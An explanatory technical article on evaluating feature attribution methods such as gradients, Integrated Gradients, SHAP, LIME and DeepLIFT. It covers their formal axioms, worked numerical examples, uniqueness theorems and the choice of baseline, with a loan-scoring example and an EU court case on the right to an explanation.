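# Evaluating feature attribution methods for explaining model predictions to users

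## What feature attributions are and what users want from them

A feature attribution is a list of scores that measure how much each input of a machine-learning model contributed to a single prediction. The inputs, or features, may be the columns of a table, the words of a text or the pixels of an image. Attributions are among the most common tools of explainable AI, the field that tries to help people understand the outputs of complex models. Software usually displays them as bar charts or, for images, as heatmaps laid over the picture.

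Suppose a lender scores loan applications with a formula. The score starts at 0.30, gains 0.01 for every €1,000 of yearly income, loses 0.02 for every €1,000 of existing debt, and gains 0.02 for every year in the current job. The lender approves applications that score 0.50 or above. An applicant with an income of €30,000, debts of €20,000 and one year in the job scores 0.22, so the lender refuses the loan. The average applicant, with an income of €40,000, debts of €10,000 and six years in the job, scores 0.62. A feature attribution for the refused applicant splits the 0.40 shortfall from the average score among the three features, assigning −0.10 to income, −0.20 to debt and −0.10 to time in the job.

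Nobody can do this arithmetic by hand for an image classifier with millions of internal weights. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) gave Google's Inception network a photograph containing an acoustic guitar. The network's top three labels were "electric guitar" (probability 0.32), "acoustic guitar" (0.24) and "Labrador" (0.21). Their attribution method, LIME, marked the parts of the image that counted towards each label, which for "electric guitar" included the fretboard. They took this as a reason to trust the network a little more, since a person might make the same mistake.

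Much of the literature follows the definition in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017). A model is a function f that turns an input x = (x₁, …, xₙ) into one number, such as the probability of a class. An attribution compares x with a baseline input x′ and returns a vector (a₁, …, aₙ), where aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to f(x). For the refused applicant, x is (30, 20, 1), the baseline is (40, 10, 6) and the attribution is (−0.10, −0.20, −0.10). The definition includes a baseline because people who blame a cause implicitly compare what happened with what would have happened without it. For images, Sundararajan and colleagues propose an all-black image as the baseline. The baseline can also be a distribution of inputs, such as the training data.

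### How the methods compute their scores

Several methods start from the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each feature changes. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, made a *saliency map* by computing the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel, which takes one backward pass through the network. A large derivative means that a tiny change to that pixel would change the score a lot. A known weakness of this approach is saturation, where the score flattens out once the evidence for a class is very strong, so the derivative can be zero even for the features that produced the score.

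*Gradient times input* multiplies each feature's derivative by the feature's value. In a linear model, this gives weight times value, which is the feature's term in the sum. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, point out that a pixel with the value zero always gets an attribution of zero, so if black is coded as zero, a black ball on a white background does not appear in the map.

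*SmoothGrad* reduces the speckling in raw gradient maps. It adds random noise to copies of the image, computes a gradient map for each copy and averages the maps. Smilkov and colleagues judged the results by eye and saw little change beyond 50 copies.

*Integrated Gradients*, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, deals with saturation by collecting gradients all the way along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

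$$a_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 g_i\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)\,d\alpha$$

Here gᵢ(z) is the derivative of f with respect to feature i at the point z, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. Even if the function is flat at x, it must have risen somewhere along the path to x, and the integral includes that rise. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient evaluations are enough to approximate the integral.

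*Grad-CAM* (2016) produces a coarser attribution, a blurry map of important regions. It weights the activation maps of the last convolutional layer, which still retains rough information about position, using the gradients of the class score at that layer. The method works only for convolutional networks.

Other methods need no access to the model's internals. *Occlusion*, which appears in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), covers part of the image with a grey square, records the change in the classifier's output, then moves the square and repeats. Occlusion also has trouble with saturation. If either of two features would be enough alone, covering one changes nothing, so both look unimportant.

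*LIME* divides the image into patches, makes copies with random subsets of the patches greyed out, and records the model's output for each copy. It then fits a small linear model to those outputs, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The coefficients of that linear model are the scores.

*SHAP* comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, and rests on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Start from the average prediction, reveal the input's feature values one at a time, and note how far the expected prediction moves at each step. The movement depends on the order of revealing, so SHAP averages over all orders. If v(S) is the expected prediction when only the features in the set S are known, and N is the set of all n features, then

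$$a_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The number of sets doubles with every added feature, so software usually estimates the sum.

*Layer-wise relevance propagation* and *DeepLIFT* work backward from the output, layer by layer, dividing each neuron's score among the neurons that feed it. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) introduced DeepLIFT, which divides the difference between a neuron's activation and its activation on a reference input. A feature can therefore receive a nonzero score even where its gradient is zero. Apart from adjustments for numerical stability, the original rules of layer-wise relevance propagation are equivalent to gradient times input, up to a scaling factor.

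On the lender's formula, three of these methods give three different lists.

| Feature | Applicant | Average | Gradient | Gradient times input | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (€1,000) | 30 | 40 | 0.01 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| Debt (€1,000) | 20 | 10 | −0.02 | −0.40 | −0.20 |
| Years in job | 1 | 6 | 0.02 | 0.02 | −0.10 |

For a linear model with independent features, SHAP reduces to the weight times the feature's difference from its average, as calculated above. Income counts in the applicant's favour under gradient times input and against the applicant under SHAP. Both results are correct, because gradient times input implicitly compares the applicant with someone who has no income, while SHAP uses the average applicant.

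On real models, explanations from different methods can differ widely. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the field (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), cites a 2022 comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The survey still lists disagreement between methods among the common failures and attributes much of it to choices of this kind that users rarely see.

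### Who uses attributions, and for what

A developer uses attributions to look for faults in a model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME's word lists for the classifier included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A developer who sees such a list can strip the headers and retrain. Developers have time to look at many predictions and can change the model.

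A professional advised by a model must decide whether to accept its prediction in a single case. In another example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts flu, and the explanation shows a doctor that sneezing and headache counted for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue counted against it. The doctor cannot retrain the model and may have only a minute or two to decide. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) lists available time and expertise among the factors likely to determine what sort of explanation a task needs.

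The person affected by a decision can neither fix the model nor overrule it. A refused applicant may want to correct wrong data, contest the refusal, or find out what would have to change before applying again. In the European Union, this user has a legal right to an explanation. The Court of Justice spelled out that right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as a bad risk. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data had been "given equal weighting".

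The Court held that the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law, entitles her to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, so that she can contest the result. Giving her a complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not meet that standard, and the system's complexity does not excuse a failure to meet it. The Court prescribed no technique, but it suggested that the Austrian court could find it clear enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

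An attribution does not directly supply that. In the invented loan case, debt has the largest SHAP score, −0.20, so an applicant might conclude that reducing debt to the average would get the loan approved. That would raise the model's output only to 0.42, and the loan would still be refused. Debt would have to fall by €14,000 for approval. With a linear formula, one can calculate this amount from the weights, but with a neural network the attribution scores are generally not enough, because a feature's effect can change as its value changes.

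### Three levels of evaluation

Users want such different things from explanations that there is no single test of whether one is good. Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted the available tests into three levels.

*Functionally-grounded evaluation*, the cheapest of the three levels, involves no human participants. Researchers compute a formal proxy for explanation quality, such as how sharply a prediction falls when they delete the top-scoring features. *Human-grounded evaluation* gives people, usually laypeople, a simplified task. They may pick the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an input and an explanation (forward simulation), or work out what would have to change for the output to change (counterfactual simulation). *Application-grounded evaluation* has practitioners do the real task or a part of it, such as doctors making diagnoses, and measures whether the explanations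 help them do it better. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding comparison with how much explanations written by other people help with the same task.

Both the cost of evaluation and the relevance of its results rise steeply from the first level to the third. Doshi-Velez and Kim considered the first level most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the stand-in, though they also allowed it for immature methods and when experiments on people would be unethical. They left open which stand-ins predict success in which applications. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) find in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* that the field still relies mostly on computed measures, with user studies comparatively rare.

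### Two links, and why the first has no answer key

Baer and colleagues argue that an attribution must accurately reflect what drives the model, and that this accuracy must then help the reader understand. The Austrian case shows that either requirement can fail without the other. "Equal weighting" is easy to understand, but according to the Viennese court that referred the case, the information the customer received pointed to very good credit standing, while the actual profiling had marked her as not creditworthy. The complete formula would have been accurate but of no use to her.

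Formal properties and computed scores concern the first link. A person choosing a method for users needs both links to hold, and so needs to know whether people who receive a better-scoring explanation understand the model better or correct it more often.

The first link is hard to check even by itself. Nobody can label how much a given pixel contributed to a network's output the way they can label whether a photograph shows a guitar, because the network is too complex to read, which is why people want attributions in the first place. When a gradient map looks like scattered noise, as Smilkov and colleagues observe, the method may be at fault or the network may really depend on scattered pixels. Sundararajan and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with every empirical test they could think of. If altering the top-scoring pixels makes the prediction collapse, the cause may be that the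 altered picture is unlike anything in the training data. A correct attribution can also fail a test of whether the scores lie inside a box drawn around the object. In their picture of a cabbage butterfly, Integrated Gradients also marked the leaf, which may well have helped the network.

There are partial exceptions. Ribeiro and colleagues trained simple classifiers that used at most ten features for any one input, so they knew which features an explanation should recover. Baer and colleagues simulated the classifier itself and fixed in advance which part of the input determined its decision. Both set-ups show which features matter but not how much credit each deserves, and even complete knowledge of a model may not settle that. The lender's formula is fully known, yet the score for income still changes sign with the method. Sundararajan and colleagues give a simpler example, a model that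 returns the lesser of two numbers. With inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero for both, Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output to the first input, while the Shapley value splits it equally. They call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective". Because they found no experiment that could separate a bad method from a bad model, they instead wrote down formal properties that any acceptable method should have.

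## Checking a method against the formal properties

A reader can check with pencil and paper whether a method satisfies an axiom. A proof that it does covers every model in a stated class, and a single counterexample refutes the claim. This approach appealed to Sundararajan and colleagues because none of their experiments could separate a faulty method from a faulty model or an artefact of the test. Only the method can be at fault when the function is small enough to work out by hand. The axioms do not test the model, so an attribution that satisfies all of them may still describe a bad model.

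The literature on feature attribution relies mostly on six formal properties. Here aᵢ(f) is the score of feature i when model f receives input x and the baseline is x′.

### Sensitivity

A method satisfies *sensitivity (a)* if aᵢ(f) ≠ 0 whenever x and x′ differ only in feature i and f(x) ≠ f(x′). Without this property, an explanation could omit the feature that changed the result. If two loan applicants differ only in their debts and the lender scores them differently, an explanation that compares them has to include debt.

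Plain gradients break this rule because of saturation. The standard example uses ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Take f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2. The output climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, and so is gradient times input, so the model's only feature gets an attribution of 0 even though it produced the entire change in output. Integrated Gradients averages the slope along the line from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so the average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives the correct total of 1.

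*Guided backpropagation* and *deconvolutional networks*, two older ways of making image heatmaps, fail for a different reason. They work backward through the network much as a gradient does, but discard negative signals at each ReLU. Consider the network f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)). With x₁ at 3, raising x₂ from 0 to 1 lowers the output from 2 to 1, yet both methods give x₂ a score of zero, so the heatmap omits this evidence against the prediction.

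*Sensitivity (b)*, which game theorists call *dummy*, addresses the opposite error by requiring that aᵢ(f) = 0 if f does not depend on feature i. For example, if a lender's formula ignores nationality, a chart explaining a refusal should not list nationality as a cause.

### Implementation invariance

*Implementation invariance* requires that if f(x) = g(x) for every x, then aᵢ(f) = aᵢ(g) for every i. Training can produce different weights that compute the same function. If a lender retrains its network and this happens, a refused applicant should still get the same reason. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) remarks that the axiom is pointless unless it refers to algorithms. A method that uses only inputs and outputs satisfies it automatically.

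Gradients satisfy implementation invariance because of the chain rule. If a quantity u affects f through an intermediate quantity h, then ∂f/∂u = (∂f/∂h)(∂h/∂u), so computing the gradient through h gives the same result as computing it directly. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation replace these gradients with *discrete gradients*, which divide the whole change in a neuron's output by the whole change in its input. Along a single chain of neurons, discrete gradients still multiply correctly because the intermediate differences cancel. (Sundararajan and colleagues use a formula of this form to express the failure of the chain rule for discrete gradients, but read literally, its two sides are equal.) The failure arises where two inputs meet in one neuron.

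Their counterexample uses two networks:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr)$$

$$g(x_1,x_2)=\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr)$$

The two could differ only where x₁ is below 1, and both output 0 there, so they are the same function. The output rises from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 1 at the input (3, 1).

In f, the value entering the outer ReLU rises by 2, from −1 to 1, while the output rises by 1, so DeepLIFT's slope for that neuron is ½. The first feature raises the value by 3 and the second lowers it by 1, so their scores are 1.5 and −0.5. The function g subtracts 1 earlier, inside the first feature's branch, so the value entering the outer ReLU rises from 0 to 1. The slope is then 1, and the scores are 2 and −1.

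| Method | Scores for f | Scores for g |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation, constants get no share | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation, constants get a share | 3, −1 | 3, −1 |
| Gradient times input | 3, −1 | 3, −1 |

Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the output among the terms of each sum in proportion to their size, so its scores depend on which terms are included. If only the features' terms are included, the scores change with how the network is wired, as DeepLIFT's do. If the constant −1 is also included, the method agrees with gradient times input and gives the same scores for both networks, but those scores add up to 2 when the output is 1.

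The guarantee does not always hold, even for gradients. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) points out that Integrated Gradients is undefined for max(x₁, x₂) on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), because the function's partial derivatives are undefined at every point on that line. Software still returns numbers because common libraries treat the slope of ReLU at zero as 0. Integrated Gradients then assigns all the credit to x₂ if the network computes the maximum as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂, but to x₁ if the network computes it as ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₁.

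### Completeness

*Completeness* means that the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), so each score is in the units of the model's output. In the loan example, debt's score of −0.20 means that debt accounts for 0.20 of the 0.40 shortfall, and a reader can check that the scores account for all of it. Sundararajan and colleagues consider completeness most useful when people use the output as a number, as with an insurance premium, rather than taking the top label. When they applied their method to a network that predicts whether a molecule is active, completeness let them report that pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46% of the prediction score and all other pairs −3%.

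A product shows how easily a method can miss the total. Let f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, with the input (2, 3) and the baseline (0, 0), so that there are 6 units to divide. The derivative for x₁ is x₂, and the derivative for x₂ is x₁. Gradient times input gives 2 × 3 = 6 to the first feature and 3 × 2 = 6 to the second, which is 12 in all. Along the straight line, the input is (2α, 3α) with α running from 0 to 1, and Integrated Gradients gives

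$$a_1=2\int_0^1 3\alpha\,d\alpha=3,\qquad a_2=3\int_0^1 2\alpha\,d\alpha=3.$$

The proof that Integrated Gradients always gets the total right takes one line. As α goes from 0 to 1, the output changes from f(x′) to f(x). By the chain rule, its rate of change at each moment is the sum, over all features, of the gradient times the speed at which that feature moves, which is xᵢ − x′ᵢ. Adding up the rates recovers the total change:

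$$f(x)-f(x')=\int_0^1\sum_{i=1}^n (x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)\,d\alpha=\sum_{i=1}^n a_i$$

Software approximates the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps, so checking completeness also tests the accuracy of the calculation. For the product above, the published approximation with 20 steps assigns 3.15 to each feature, a total of 6.30 instead of 6. With 300 steps, the total is 6.02. Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to compare the sum of the attributions with the difference between the model's outputs at the input and the baseline, and to add steps if they disagree. Their highly nonlinear translation model needed between 100 and 1,000 steps.

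They also describe completeness as a stronger version of sensitivity (a), since if only one feature changed, its attribution must equal the whole difference in output. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, add a missing condition that the method must give zero to features that did not change. Otherwise it could satisfy completeness by attributing the whole difference to an unchanged feature. Integrated Gradients meets the condition because it multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which is zero for unchanged features. Sarpong and Commey repeat the implication without the condition in their 2026 survey.

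### Linearity and symmetry

*Linearity* requires that aᵢ(bf + cg) = b·aᵢ(f) + c·aᵢ(g) for any numbers b and c. If a lender averages the outputs of two models, the explanation of the average should be the average of the two explanations. If the lender reports scores out of 100 instead of out of 1, every attribution should be multiplied by 100.

Linearity and sensitivity (b) together imply implementation invariance. Suppose f and g are two networks that compute the same function. Their difference, f − g, is zero everywhere and depends on no feature, so sensitivity (b) requires all its scores to be zero. Linearity then requires f and g to have the same scores. This gives a quick way to check claims about a method. DeepLIFT passes scores through a final weighted sum linearly, so a network that outputs f − g for the pair above gets 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 for the first feature and −0.5 + 1 = 0.5 for the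 second. DeepLIFT thus gives the two features opposite, nonzero scores even though the network's output is always zero, so it violates sensitivity (b) as well as implementation invariance.

*Symmetry* requires that aᵢ(f) = aⱼ(f) if swapping features i and j never changes f and the two features have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. For example, if two people with identical incomes apply for a joint loan and the lender uses only the sum of their incomes, the two incomes should get equal scores.

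### The Shapley value's axioms

The Shapley value comes with its own uniqueness theorem, which Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953. It concerns a value function v, which assigns a number to every set S of features and zero to the empty set. For SHAP, v(S) is the expected prediction given S, minus the average prediction. There are four axioms:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to v(N), where N is the set of all features.
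- Symmetry: if adding i or adding j to any set that has neither always makes the same difference to v, then i and j get equal scores.
- Dummy: if adding i to a set never changes v, then i gets zero.
- Linearity: the scores for a weighted sum of value functions are the same weighted sum of the scores.

Only one rule satisfies all four properties, and it is the one SHAP uses. It takes the change in the model's output when a feature is revealed and averages it over all orders of revealing the features. The factor |S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n! in the formula given earlier is the fraction of the n! orders in which exactly the features in S come before feature i.

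The proof uses the fact that every value function v is a weighted sum of simple games, one for each set T of features. The game for T has value 1 if every member of T is present and 0 otherwise. In this game, dummy gives zero to every feature outside T, and symmetry and efficiency split the 1 equally among the members. By linearity, the attributions for v are the same weighted sum of the attributions for the simple games. For example, the product x₁x₂ at (2, 3), with missing features set to zero, has value 6 if both features are present and 0 otherwise. This is six times the game for T = {1, 2}, so each feature gets 3.

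Sarpong and Commey also describe how Lundberg and Lee derived the same rule from completeness and two other requirements. A feature at its baseline value must get a score of zero, and the method must be *consistent*. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much to every set of features as before, the feature's score does not fall. Without consistency, a feature's score could fall after a developer made the model rely on it more.

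All these guarantees hold for v, which may behave differently from the model. Janzing and colleagues give an example with two features that are each 0 or 1 with equal probability and always have the same value. The model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, so it ignores the second feature. If v(S) is the expected prediction conditional on the features in S, learning that x₂ = 1 raises it from ½ to 1, because x₁ must also be 1. Learning x₂ after x₁ adds nothing, so the second feature's Shapley value is the average of ½ and 0, which is ¼. This satisfies the dummy axiom for v but violates sensitivity (b) for f, because a feature the model ignores gets a nonzero score. If the missing feature is instead drawn independently of the known one, the score is 0. So before relying on the Shapley axioms, one has to know which value function the software uses.

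### What the uniqueness theorems prove

Sundararajan and colleagues argued that the properties Integrated Gradients satisfies leave no other reasonable choice of method. Their argument had two steps, and both later needed repair.

Their argument starts from *path methods*. Such a method moves from the baseline to the input along some curve γ(t) and collects each feature's gradient as the feature moves:

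$$a_i=\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(\gamma(t)\bigr)\,\gamma_i'(t)\,dt$$

Integrated Gradients follows the straight line from the baseline to the input. Changing the features one at a time also traces a path, and the Shapley value with a fixed baseline is the average attribution over all n! such paths, where n is the number of features. Sundararajan and colleagues stated that path methods are the only methods that satisfy implementation invariance, sensitivity (b), linearity and completeness. They relied on a theorem that Eric Friedman published in 2004.

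Friedman's theorem is about averages of path methods, as Janzing and colleagues correctly say. It comes from the study of cost sharing, where f is the cost of meeting several people's demands. This cost is zero when nobody demands anything and never falls when a demand rises, and nobody pays a negative share. Under those conditions, and for smooth cost functions, a sharing rule satisfies completeness, linearity and dummy exactly when it is an average of *monotone* path methods, in which each demand moves in only one direction.

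A neural network's output can go down as well as up, and its attributions can be negative. Lundstrom and colleagues showed with a small counterexample that this difference makes the claim for deep networks false. With f = x₁x₂ again, the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 0), a path can go up to (0, 1), across to (1, 1) and down to (1, 0) instead of going straight to the input. The first leg contributes nothing, the second gives x₁ a score of 1, and the third gives x₂ a score of −1. All four properties hold. Yet x₂ and the output are both 0 at each end of the path, and no average of monotone paths could produce a negative score for a function that never decreases as its inputs increase.

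Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the claim by adding an axiom, *non-decreasing positivity*, under which no feature may get a negative score if moving any feature from its baseline value towards its input value never lowers the output. This is easy to defend to a user, because negative scores would not help an applicant who is better than the baseline on every feature. With this axiom added, the methods that satisfy completeness, linearity and sensitivity (b) on smooth models are exactly the averages of monotone path methods. The result extends to ReLU networks when the paths do not run along kinks. They left open whether a method that is not an average of path methods could satisfy the original properties without the extra axiom.

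The second step was to pick one path. Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry, but Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, found others that do. Symmetry only restricts the path when two features have the same value in the input and the same value in the baseline, so a method can follow the straight line in those cases and a different path in others. Lerma and Lucas called their counterexample artificial and saw no reason to give up the straight line, which remains the simplest choice.

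Lundstrom and Razaviyayn closed this gap with *affine scale invariance*, the requirement that scores not depend on units. Suppose a model multiplies a temperature in Fahrenheit by 0.01 and the reading is 100 °F. Gradient times input gives a score of 1.00. If the model and the reading are converted to Celsius, the score becomes 0.68, because 0 °C and 0 °F are different temperatures. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 50 °F, or 10 °C, gives 0.50 in both units. For path methods, affine scale invariance means that every path is a stretched copy of the path from all zeros to all ones. Under symmetry, that path must be the diagonal, so every stretched copy is a straight line. Among methods that use a single monotone path, only Integrated Gradients therefore satisfies both symmetry and affine scale invariance.

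The words "a single path" exclude the Shapley value, so this theorem gives no reason to prefer Integrated Gradients to it. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give other sets of axioms that distinguish the two methods. One set starts from how a method divides credit for a product of powers. Take f = x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ with a baseline of zero and both inputs equal to 2. The Shapley value splits the output equally, while Integrated Gradients gives 100/101 of it to x₁, in proportion to the powers. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn find the second split more equitable. But setting x₂ to zero makes the output zero, so someone who wants to know what happens without x₂ might reasonably prefer the equal split. They also think it unlikely that there is a single best method.

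### How similar the axioms force attributions to be

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) shows that the usual axioms allow only one set of attributions when a model is linear. If a model uses only one feature, completeness and sensitivity (b) require a method to give that feature all the credit. Linearity extends this to any weighted sum. Every method that satisfies the three axioms must therefore score a feature as its weight times the difference between its value and the baseline value. This is why SHAP and Integrated Gradients agree on the lender's formula when the average applicant is the baseline.

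A smooth model is a linear function plus a remainder R that reflects its curvature. By linearity, for any chosen point x₀,

$$a_i(f)=\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x_0)\,(x_i-x'_i)+a_i(R)$$

So every such method equals a form of gradient times input plus a correction. Taimeskhanov and Garreau showed that, for inputs between 0 and 1, the correction is at most L·n·M/2, where L limits how much the attribution can change when the model changes slightly, n is the number of features, and M is the model's greatest curvature. They conclude that completeness and sensitivity (b) are too restrictive, and suggest that known faults of gradient times input, such as a tendency to act as an edge detector, may carry over to any method that satisfies both properties.

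The bound is loose for large models, since it grows with both the number of features and the curvature. It also does not cover Integrated Gradients, which has no finite L. The function ε·sin(k(x₁ − x₂)) never exceeds ε, but at (1, 1) with a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives its features scores of εk and −εk, whose size grows without limit as k increases. However, Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a line, so its scores stay close to gradient times distance if the gradient hardly changes along that line. Methods that satisfy all the axioms therefore give similar scores where a model is nearly linear, but they can still disagree where it bends sharply, as in the lesser-of-two-numbers example.

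### The methods compared

Developers of new methods still defend them by addressing each axiom separately. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) presents a path method for features that influence one another. The paper states and proves each property the method inherits and explains the one it does not satisfy. Some of the proofs need extra conditions on the causal structure that the user supplies.

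For older methods, Sarpong and Commey compiled a matrix of 27 methods and nine properties. It confirms that Integrated Gradients and the exact Shapley value satisfy all six properties discussed here, and that guided backpropagation satisfies none. Several other entries are wrong when checked by hand. The matrix lists plain gradients and gradient times input as failing symmetry, but if swapping two inputs never changes the function's output, their derivatives are equal wherever the inputs are equal. It also lists DeepLIFT as satisfying sensitivity (b), which the f − g network disproves. Replacing x₁ with 2x₁ in that network shows that DeepLIFT violates symmetry too, because the function is always zero but the scores at (2, 2) are −1 and 1. The survey marks implementation invariance for the standard rules of DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation as "yes" in one table and "conditional"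 in another.

It also lists Grad-CAM as linear, but linearity requires the scores to reverse sign when the model's output does, and Grad-CAM's cannot because it sets negative totals to zero. This step can also give a score of zero to a feature that lowered the prediction. And because Grad-CAM scores regions of an internal layer, a pixel that the model ignores can be highlighted along with its neighbours.

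Which properties LIME satisfies depends on its settings. According to the survey, it satisfies sensitivity (a), but Sundararajan and colleagues say this isn't guaranteed, because all of LIME's samples may fall where the model's output is flat. That can happen if LIME samples values close to the input. If it instead switches features to their baseline values, it detects the change in output, unless it drops the feature to keep the explanation short. Dropping features this way also breaks linearity.

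How much a failure matters depends on the user. A developer who only wants a ranking of suspicious features does not need completeness, but a customer who reads the scores as shares of a price does. In the table, "yes" means the property holds for every model on which the method is defined, "no" means it fails for some of those models, and "varies" means the answer depends on the method's version or settings.

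| Method | Sensitivity (a) | Sensitivity (b) | Implementation invariance | Completeness | Linearity | Symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (signed) | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Gradient times input | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| SmoothGrad (signed, exact average) | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Guided backpropagation | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| Grad-CAM | no | no | no | no | no | no |
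| DeepLIFT (standard rule) | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | varies | varies | varies | varies | varies | varies |
| Occlusion, one feature at a time | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| LIME | varies | varies | yes | varies | varies | varies |
| Shapley value, fixed baseline | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Integrated Gradients | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

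## Choosing the baseline, the features and the meaning of "missing"

Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value both satisfy all six axioms, yet they give different attributions in the example of the lesser of two numbers. Suppose a lender sets the size of a loan with f(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁, x₂), where x₁ is the loan the applicant's income can support and x₂ is the loan the collateral can support, both in units of €100,000. An applicant with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3 gets a loan of 1. The baseline is (0, 0), which gives no loan.

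Integrated Gradients moves along the line (α, 3α). Income is the smaller number at every point after the start, so the output rises one for one with x₁ and does not respond to x₂:

$$a_1=1\int_0^1 1\,d\alpha=1,\qquad a_2=3\int_0^1 0\,d\alpha=0$$

The Shapley value averages each feature's contribution over the two orders in which the features can be added. If income is added first, the output stays at min(1, 0) = 0. Adding collateral then raises it to 1, so collateral is credited with the full increase. If collateral is added first, the output stays at min(0, 3) = 0, and income is credited with the full increase. Each feature therefore gets an attribution of ½.

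Both lists add up to 1, so both satisfy completeness, which therefore gives no reason to prefer one. The scores 1 and 0 are more useful to an applicant who wants a larger loan, because extra collateral would not help. The equal split is more useful to someone who wants to know what the loan depended on, because there would be no loan without both features.

Changing the baseline can remove the disagreement. If the same applicant is compared with someone who has 2 for both income and collateral and gets a loan of 2, both methods give −1 to income and 0 to collateral. Income's score changes sign under both methods, although the model and the applicant are the same.

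### What each baseline compares

The lender's linear formula from earlier clearly shows what a baseline does, because all methods that satisfy the axioms give the same attributions for this formula. The refused applicant, with the values (30, 20, 1), scores 0.22.

| Baseline | Its score | Income | Debt | Years in job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0.30 | +0.30 | −0.40 | +0.02 | −0.08 |
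| Average applicant (40, 10, 6) | 0.62 | −0.10 | −0.20 | −0.10 | −0.40 |
| Barely approved applicant (30, 10, 5) | 0.50 | 0 | −0.20 | −0.08 | −0.28 |

Income helps the applicant in the first row, hurts in the second and makes no difference in the third. Someone who was refused probably cares most about the third comparison, but software rarely uses it by default.

For images, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that the network scores near zero and that contains no signal. A near-zero score is not enough, because a picture of a microscope can be altered imperceptibly so that the network scores it zero for "elephant", and attributions computed from that baseline may then reflect the altered picture. They chose a black image over random noise, which also meets both conditions, partly because black can give cleaner pictures of edges.

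Like gradient times input, Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives a pure black pixel zero attribution even if the network relies on it, as it might in a photograph of a dark mole. Sarpong and Commey consider an all-zero baseline almost always wrong for images and prefer a blurred or average image. But blurring hardly changes areas of uniform colour, so a blurred baseline gives them almost no attribution. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues replace the numerical vector that represents each word with zeros. No real word has that vector, but training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so zero is a reasonable way to represent an unimportant word.

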